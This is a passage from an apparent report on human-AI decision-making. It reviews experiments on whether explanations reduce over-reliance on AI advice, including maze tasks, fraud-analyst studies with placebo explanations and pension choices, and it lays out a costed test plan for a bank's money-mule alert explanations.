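Fok and Weld think these failures have a common cause. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model works. In their example, if an AI's answer is only that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

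They list 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. In 21 of those, including the experiment by Jesus and colleagues with fraud analysts, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

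The list is only suggestive, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and multiple-choice questions, where someone can look up or demonstrate the right answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort. To test this, they asked participants recruited online to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time.

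In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with its path highlighted. The path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, because these were laborious to solve but the highlighted path was still easy to follow.

The next experiments varied the effort needed to check the path and the reward for checking it. Writing the same path out as "left, left, up, right" led to more over-reliance than highlighting it, and did no better than giving no explanation. Turning the path blue after it crossed a wall reduced over-reliance to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People over-relied less when offered a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze than when offered one cent.

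*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites similar evidence from clinical work that people deferred more to automated advice as it became harder to corroborate.

In the invented account, "high-risk behaviour" is like the maze without a path, because no record could contradict it. The analyst must either investigate from the beginning or trust the system. She can check "€38,000, compared with €4,000 in a usual week" in the ledger within a minute or two. With the costs used earlier, investigating before escalating was worthwhile only if it cost little.

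### A true fact can support a wrong conclusion

The maze has an advantage that the bank lacks. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, but a ledger that shows €38,000 does not prove that the customer is a mule. Checking the explanation and checking the alert are different tasks, and the easiest facts to confirm may do nothing to separate guilty customers from innocent ones:

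| Statement | Where to check it | Would a treasurer's record differ from a mule's? |
|---|---|---|
| The account shows high-risk behaviour | Nowhere | Cannot be tested |
| €38,000 arrived, compared with a usual €4,000 | Ledger | No |
| 16 payers were new | List of payers | No |
| The payers share a purpose | Payment references | Often, but a mule's victims may all write "flat deposit" |
| The money went to a supplier that fits the purpose | Outgoing payments | Usually |

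An analyst who confirms the second and third statements may feel that she has tested the alert. Her check usefully rules out a data error, but the account's score of 0.91 already reflects both facts. Only the last two rows can add evidence about the customer, so the explanation should direct her to them first.

Fok and Weld call this kind of failure "plausible but wrong". They illustrate it with a negative film review that an AI classifies as positive. The highlighted words do praise the film, but the negative verdict comes later. They also describe the reverse, in which the AI is right but gives a bad reason, so a person who notices it rejects a correct answer.

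They conclude, contrary to the earlier argument for faithfulness, that an unfaithful explanation is enough for a single decision if it lets the person verify the answer. For alerts, this is partly right. Payment references can settle a case even if the model never used them, but the explanation should still list them separately from the facts that raised the alert, as recommended earlier.

### What the user already knows

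Whether people notice that a plausible reason is wrong depends partly on what they know. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession a short biography described. They judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the AI's answers, ten of which were right. Eight cases came with a feature attribution, and the other eight came with two similar examples, each shown with the AI's answer and the true answer.

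The participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer, like the one who knew that truck drivers hauling private goods earn well. Some disagreed with the weight the AI had given a fact. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case, especially when it had been wrong about both similar cases. Participants without a strong view tended to search the explanation for a mistake and accept the AI's answer if they found none.

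| Accuracy | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Attributions increased over-reliance, but similar cases did not. Attributions also sometimes led people to reject correct advice. In six of the 95 decisions where the person had been right alone and the AI agreed, the person switched to a wrong answer, mostly because they disputed some detail of the attribution. This never happened with similar cases.

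The experiment was small, its statistics were exploratory, and most participants had experience with machine learning. But it suggests why showing similar loans had no measurable effect in Cau and Spano's study. Those loans came with only the model's predictions, so participants couldn't see where the model had been wrong.

Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions were simulated, these figures cannot predict how often radiologists would err with a real product.

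*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model that explains why specific reasons might sometimes make an alert less persuasive. In the model, a person and an AI can disagree because the AI detected a fact she missed or because they weigh the same facts differently. A missed fact always persuades her, but a different weighting does so only if her own skill at weighing facts is low enough.

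If the AI gives no reasons, she has to average over the two possibilities. Suppose the analyst is inclined to close an alert. She would think the system 80% likely to be right if it had seen a payment she missed, but only 30% likely if it had merely weighed known payments differently. If she considers both equally likely, her estimate is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55,

and because the model's decision-maker follows whichever answer is more probable, she escalates. An explanation that lists only payments she has already examined lowers the figure to 30%, and she closes the alert. "High-risk behaviour" would have persuaded her by leaving open the possibility of a hidden fact.

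In Li and colleagues' model, hiding an AI's reasons usually makes decisions less accurate, but there are two exceptions. First, people who fear looking incompetent may reject good advice when the reasons would show others that the AI reasoned better than they did, so hiding the reasons can make them more willing to accept it. Second, hiding the reasons can encourage people to gather more evidence, because they can't use the explanation to judge the advice. The second exception matters for banks, where staff may accept a neat explanation instead of investigating. However, these results assume a perfectly rational user and an AI that never reports false facts. If the AI reports some false facts but misses no true ones, hiding its reasons makes it less persuasive.

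### When most alerts are false

Wrong alerts do harm when people over-rely on them, but they can also lead people to neglect true alerts. An analyst who has cleared innocent customers all morning will expect the next one to be innocent too. Human-factors researchers call this neglect the *cry-wolf effect*, and hospital staff know it as *alert fatigue*. People also react strongly to seeing an algorithm make a mistake, so Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants during the main task of their maze experiments whether the AI had been right.

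Lowering the alert threshold could lead a bank to catch fewer money mules. In an example with invented figures, 60 of 100 alerts are for mules, and analysts have time for full reviews that identify 95% of the mules, or 57. The bank then lowers the threshold and gets 300 alerts, 75 of them for mules. Analysts now have time only for a quick look and expect most customers to be innocent, so they identify 60% of the mules, or 45. That is 12 fewer than before, even though the alerts include 15 more mules.

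Generic summaries make this worse because a true alert carries the same text as the false ones before it. Specific facts give the analyst some basis for deciding which alerts deserve a full review. The bank can also show when a similar alert was cleared before. If the club travels every January, the explanation could include a note that an analyst cleared a similar inflow last year, with a link to her reasons.

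When fewer alerts are false, professionals may trust the system too much. The mammogram experiment showed radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one to establish the system's credibility. An analyst at OCBC used to clear about four in ten alerts as false, and with the new model she clears about one in nine. She now has less reason to ignore alerts and is more tempted to accept them without checking.

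### Remedies and their costs

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Every remedy has drawbacks, and for some, nobody has measured the benefit.

Giving facts against the alert as well as for it belongs to the first group. Fok and Weld give a reason to expect this to help, though they present it as a conjecture, without an experiment. If an AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest and draws only the path to that exit, a person cannot judge the claim. She would need to compare the paths to all three. Similarly, an analyst needs to see what an innocent explanation of the facts would look like. The extra text takes time to read, and a fact in the customer's favour can mislead if the model has already taken it into account.

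Asking users for their own judgement first can reduce over-reliance but also make them use correct advice less. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found both effects with *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they can use the AI's help, for example by delaying the explanation. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Users can also abandon correct answers they reached on their own, as the physicians in the language model study did with about 35% of theirs when the model was wrong.

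Three extra minutes per alert would add about 15 hours of work a month at a bank with OCBC's 302 monthly alerts. The bank could save time by asking analysts for a first judgement only before they request a block, when a mistake harms the customer most. The question should be one the analyst can answer from the records, such as "What innocent purpose would explain these payments, and which record would show it?"

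A model's uncertainty is easy to state, and the three ambiguous results on Fok and Weld's list suggest that showing an AI's confidence can sometimes help as much as an explanation. But Cau and Spano's participants mostly accepted a wrong prediction when the model was confident. Analysts also can't tell from a score of 0.91 which nine of 100 customers are innocent. An explanation such as "Of the 50 most similar alerts, analysts cleared five, four of them for people collecting money for a group" gives the same warning and also gives analysts something to look for.

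Links to source records make a claim easier to check only if people open them. The physicians in the study may have taken the citations themselves as a sign of reliability. Displaying the 16 payment references beside the claim about new payers would be safer than displaying a link, because the analyst would see "ski trip" without having to open anything. Showing the references is also the closest a bank can come to the path that turned blue. Code can highlight a record that conflicts with the suspicion, such as an equally large inflow in the same week last year, but it will not find every innocent explanation.

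The maze bonuses suggest that a bank should also look at what it rewards. If managers criticise analysts for missed mules but never for needless escalations, analysts gain little by checking a persuasive alert. Reviewing a sample of escalated cases for overlooked innocent explanations would give them a reason to check.

For the invented account, the bank could keep the corrected explanation given earlier as far as the cut-off, then continue:

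> These facts fit a money mule, but they also fit someone collecting money for a group. If it is a group collection, the payments should share a purpose (T2), and the money should go to a supplier that fits that purpose (T3). The model did not use the payment references or recipients, which appear below. Analysts cleared five of the 50 most similar alerts.

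## Testing whether the explanation improves decisions

Analysts might decide no better with the revised explanation than with the score alone, so the explanation needs to be tested with them. Two experiments with the same three professionals show how much the result depends on the test's design.

The three were fraud analysts who reviewed card payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves most payments and rejects the riskiest, so people mainly see the ones in between, where the model is unsure. This made their task harder in one respect than reviewing the invented account, whose score is 0.91.

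### The same analysts, two experiments

Jesus and colleagues first showed the analysts the payment data alone, then added the model's score, and finally added a list of the six inputs with the largest attributions. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees) each produced a third of the lists. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
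|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

The analysts did best without help from the model. With only its score, they were faster but barely more accurate than chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. According to the paper's summary, all three explanations improved on the score alone, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

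Even that ranking depends on the share of frauds in the sample, which was 50%, compared with about 15% among the payments that analysts normally review. If the analysts had caught the same proportion of frauds and blocked the same proportion of legitimate payments at the 15% rate, they would have been right 77% of the time with the data alone and 78–80% with explanations, reversing the ranking.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but different payments. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They reviewed 500 payments with each version of the screen, up from 200 or 300.

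The researchers also added two *placebo explanations*, which look like explanations but lack the content that should make them useful. One listed model inputs chosen at random. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If real explanations help because of what they contain, they should lead to better decisions than placebos.

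### Counting mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Let B be the total value of the legitimate payments that analysts block, F the value of the frauds they approve, and L the value of all legitimate payments. Then

regret = ((β + δλ)B + αF) / ((1 + λ)L).

A legitimate customer is worth the payment itself plus future purchases, which the researchers put at three times its value (λ = 3). If an analyst blocks the payment, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale (β = 0.5) and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (δ = 0.1). An approved fraud costs three times its value (α = 3), because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. With these values, the formula becomes

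regret = (0.8B + 3F) / 4L.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. She approves eight of the frauds and blocks ten legitimate payments. The retailer loses 8 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $3,200 out of a possible $34,000, so the regret is 9.4%. She was right 82 times. If she had approved everything, she would have been right 85 times, but the regret would have been 13.2%.

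The actual results were:

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per payment | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
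| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

(TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and the earlier experiment used it too.)

None of the differences in regret was statistically significant, so the explanations gave no measurable benefit over the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by accuracy when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The weights are estimates, but Amarasinghe and colleagues still found no significant differences when they tried a range of other values.

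The score cut the average time by about 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, each of which carries a ten-minute penalty in the averages. Adding explanations slowed the analysts again, significantly for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

Meanwhile, the analysts became more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, the explanation with the highest regret. With the placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than in any other version, although the data and the score were still on the screen. Although they could tell a poor explanation from a reasonable one, they made no better decisions with the reasonable one.

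### What the analysts asked for

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations could point them to parts of the data worth looking at. They wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the payment data and compare with their own or their team's usual practice. They thought it would help to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments. One wanted all the important information in a single window, without scrolling.

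One analyst ignored explanations that made no sense and so worked faster, while another read and double-checked every one. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports similar checking among crime analysts, who often compared an AI's suggestions with the results of their traditional methods.

The explanation of the invented account already meets most of these requests, since it links each fact to its records and shows the payment references and how similar alerts ended. But these requests are preferences, and the same analysts also felt surer of their decisions with LIME, so a bank shouldn't assume that giving analysts what they asked for will improve their decisions.

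### How much the second experiment proves

The second experiment was more realistic than the first, but it does not show that explanations are useless, partly because all three analysts saw the conditions in the same order. They worked first with the data alone, then with the score, then with TreeSHAP and the other explanations, and last with the placebos. The effects of practice or boredom therefore can't be separated from the effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations over time, which would make the placebos look less harmful than they are.

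A more serious weakness is the number of frauds. At a rate of 15%, 500 payments contain only about 75. If analysts catch 40% of 75 frauds, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 75) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP, a drop that would matter a great deal to a retailer but could still be chance. The usual formula for the number of cases needed to tell two rates apart is

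n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 49% and 38%, the formula gives about 315 frauds for each version of the screen. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, each version needs about 2,100 payments, and the experiment had less than a quarter of that.

The analysts caught fewer frauds with each of the five kinds of explanation, real or placebo, than with the score alone. The explanations may have distracted them. But all five came after the score-only condition, so tiredness could also have caused the drop.

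The estimates of regret are just as uncertain. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) recalculated them from the same data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They estimated regret at 9.2% for the score alone (90% interval 6.8% to 11.2%) and 9.7% for TreeSHAP (90% interval 7.8% to 11.6%). A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that TreeSHAP could have lowered regret by up to 2.4 percentage points or raised it by up to 3.4.

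The explanations in the experiment were lists of inputs with attributions, shown in green or red. None included a cut-off, a baseline, or a pointer to the record the analyst should open. The result is evidence against adding such lists to a screen that already has a score, but it provides little evidence about whether a specific trigger would help.

A later experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, fixed the problem with the order by randomizing it. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of fraud detection, credit, health and income cases, each with either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP. None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Technical measures of the explanations' quality did not predict whether people would find them clear.

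One of those three used counterfactual cases as its point of comparison, but it still displayed attributions, so it didn't show how far an inflow would have to fall. The experiment's estimates were also imprecise, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. However, a broader analysis cited in *Explanations are a Means to an End* also found that explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions. It covered 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which provided explanations.

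### Satisfaction is a poor substitute for performance

A bank could skip the counting and ask its analysts which explanation they like. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested what can be learned from such a question. They asked 189 people in the US to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing their state pension. The best age depends on things like how long the person will live and what their spouse is entitled to.

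Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 received no explanation. Another received placebo explanations that only repeated the answer, such as a statement that filing at 70 pays this person the most. The third group received explanations that gave a usable reason, for example that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then decided ten new cases without explanations.

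| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Usable reason | 2.52 |

People who had read usable reasons made significantly smaller errors than those who had read placebo explanations. Their advantage over people with no explanation was less certain, because it was significant for the bonus they earned for accuracy (p = .036) but not for the size of their errors (p = .073). The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have distinguished the usable reasons from the placebos.

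This is the most encouraging result in this section for specific explanations. Unlike fraud analysts, though, the participants were learning a fixed set of rules from explanations that were always right.

Placebos are also useful for testing text from a language model. Lukassen and colleagues used them in experiments where language models were the readers, and found that adding text raised the readers' confidence, whatever the text contained. In another test, real explanations seemed to make the readers worse at spotting predictions that were unreliable because the inputs were unlike the forecasting model's training data. People may react differently, but a bank that compares a written explanation only with no explanation cannot tell whether the content had any effect.

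### Screening explanations before using analysts' time

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so Martin and colleagues tried replacing the analysts with a machine learning model. They trained one model to predict fraud from what an analyst would see: the payment, the score and the explanation. They trained another without the explanation and compared the two models' regret on 500 new payments. If the explanation makes no difference to the simulated analyst, it may not be worth testing on real analysts.

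The simulated analyst had a regret of 9.7% without an explanation, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter and 10.3% with LIME. These differences were not significant, which matches the result with the real analysts. But both experiments had wide margins of error, so this match is weak evidence that the simulation works. The simulated analyst was also no better than the fraud model's own score at predicting which individual payments the real analysts would reject.

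Simulations can still expose a bad explanation with little effort. When Martin and colleagues removed the payment data and left only the score and the explanation, regret stayed almost the same with TreeInterpreter but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. This is probably because LIME's explanations vary so little. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the same input appeared in 90% of them.

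A bank could run a similar check on the invented system by training a simple model on past alerts, using only the facts in the explanation, including whether the payment references share a purpose and who received the money. If those facts don't separate mules from innocent customers, the bank should choose different ones before showing them to analysts. If they do, the explanation still has to pass a harder test with analysts, who may not read every fact the simulation used.

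*Explanations are a Means to an End* adds another check that builds on the upper limit described earlier. The bank uses decisions its analysts made without explanations to work out how much of that possible gain they already achieve. If they achieve nearly all of it, a better explanation can improve their decisions only slightly.

### A test plan for the invented bank

If the bank's explanation passes these checks, the bank needs to compare four versions of the screen. All four include the score and give access to the same customer records.

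| Version | What the analyst reads | What comparing it with the specific version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | "Score: 0.91" | Whether the text is worth the time it takes to read |
| Generic summary | "This account shows unusual activity and elevated risk factors." | Whether specific facts help more than vague ones |
| Specific trigger | The full explanation from the end of the previous section | – |
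| Specific but irrelevant | "The customer made 14 card payments, compared with 11 in a usual week. Six were before noon." | Whether the facts help, or whether any precise detail is persuasive |

The irrelevant facts must be true, have no effect on the score, and take up about as much space as the relevant ones. The bank should use closed alerts for the test, since a placebo explanation on a live alert could harm a customer.

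**Choosing the cases.** The bank needs alerts whose outcomes it knows from evidence other than the analyst's original decision, such as a victim's report or a coach company's invoice. It should add alerts known to be wrong, because only about nine in 100 live alerts with a score of 0.91 concern innocent customers, too few to measure how often analysts escalate them. Suppose the bank expects analysts to escalate 45% of innocent customers with the generic summary and hopes to reduce that to 30%. The formula gives about 160 innocent customers for each version. Adding 480 mules brings each version to 640 alerts, a quarter of them wrong.

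This departs from the real rate, which Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised in the first experiment. The bank can reduce the resulting bias by reporting results for mules and innocent customers separately, then weighting them by the groups' real proportions. Analysts who notice more innocent customers than usual may still become more willing to close alerts.

**Assigning the versions.** Four analysts each review all 640 alerts, 160 in each version, and no two analysts see the same alert in the same version. A computer shuffles the order of the alerts so that practice and tiredness affect all four versions about equally. At ten minutes per alert, the test takes each analyst about 107 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. The analysts should practise with every version and get feedback before the test begins, because the three fraud analysts said they normally learn from feedback,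 which the experiment didn't give them. The results may not apply beyond these four analysts, so a bank with more analysts should spread the alerts among them.

The main outcomes are the share of innocent customers escalated (over-reliance) and the share of mules closed. The bank should also record the time per alert, whether the analyst read the payment references before deciding, and how confident the analyst was. If confidence rises while the decisions stay the same, the explanation is persuading analysts without helping them.

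The bank should convert the two main outcomes into money before it decides. Suppose the specific explanation reduces the share of innocent customers escalated from 45% to 30% but raises the share of mules whose alerts are closed from 5% to 6%. In 100 live alerts, with 91 mules and nine innocent customers, that means 1.35 fewer needless escalations and 0.91 more missed mules. The analysts would be right slightly more often, but at the costs used earlier, the bank would save €675 on escalations and lose €9,100 on missed mules.

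In about 20 more alerts, the specific version of the explanation could contain a deliberate mistake, such as a usual inflow of €400 instead of €4,000. These alerts show whether analysts open the record and notice the error, and they don't count towards the main results. The bank should tell the analysts about the planted mistakes afterwards.

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) describes a design in which people decide with the AI's prediction, then see the explanation and decide again. This separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) similarly counted how often people changed their first judgement of security alerts, some of them false, after reading the explanation. A bank should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong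 to right. It should also run this as a separate, smaller test, because making analysts commit to a first judgement can itself reduce over-reliance.

The bank should choose its sample size and its main comparison, the specific version against the generic summary, before the test starts, and it should not stop as soon as the results look good. If the two versions work equally well, someone who checks five times during the test and stops at the first p-value below .05 has about a 14% chance of finding a difference anyway, rather than 5%. One check halfway through is enough, and the bank should stop early only if the difference is overwhelming (say, p < .001) or if one version is clearly causing analysts to miss mules. If the full test shows no useful gain over the score alone, the bank should keep the score and drop the explanation.

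**Watching for missed mules after release.** The test can't rule out the small but expensive increase in missed mules in the example above. Telling 5% from 6% would take more than 8,000 mules per version, and with 480, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points. The bank should therefore introduce the explanation gradually. For the first six months, it could show the explanation on a randomly chosen half of live alerts and only the score on the other half. At a bank with OCBC's 302 alerts a month, that gives about 900 alerts per version, including roughly 80 innocent customers, which is enough to detect a large harmful effect. The two versions would differ only in the explanation, unlike the old and new systems that OCBC compared.

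Senior investigators should also review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the explanation. Even if they find no mules among 100 closed alerts, up to 3% of all closed alerts could still involve mules, so the sampling has to continue as long as the bank uses the explanation. The bank should repeat a shorter version of the test when it retrains the model or rewrites the text. Analysts who have learned to skip part of an explanation may keep skipping it after the bank improves it.
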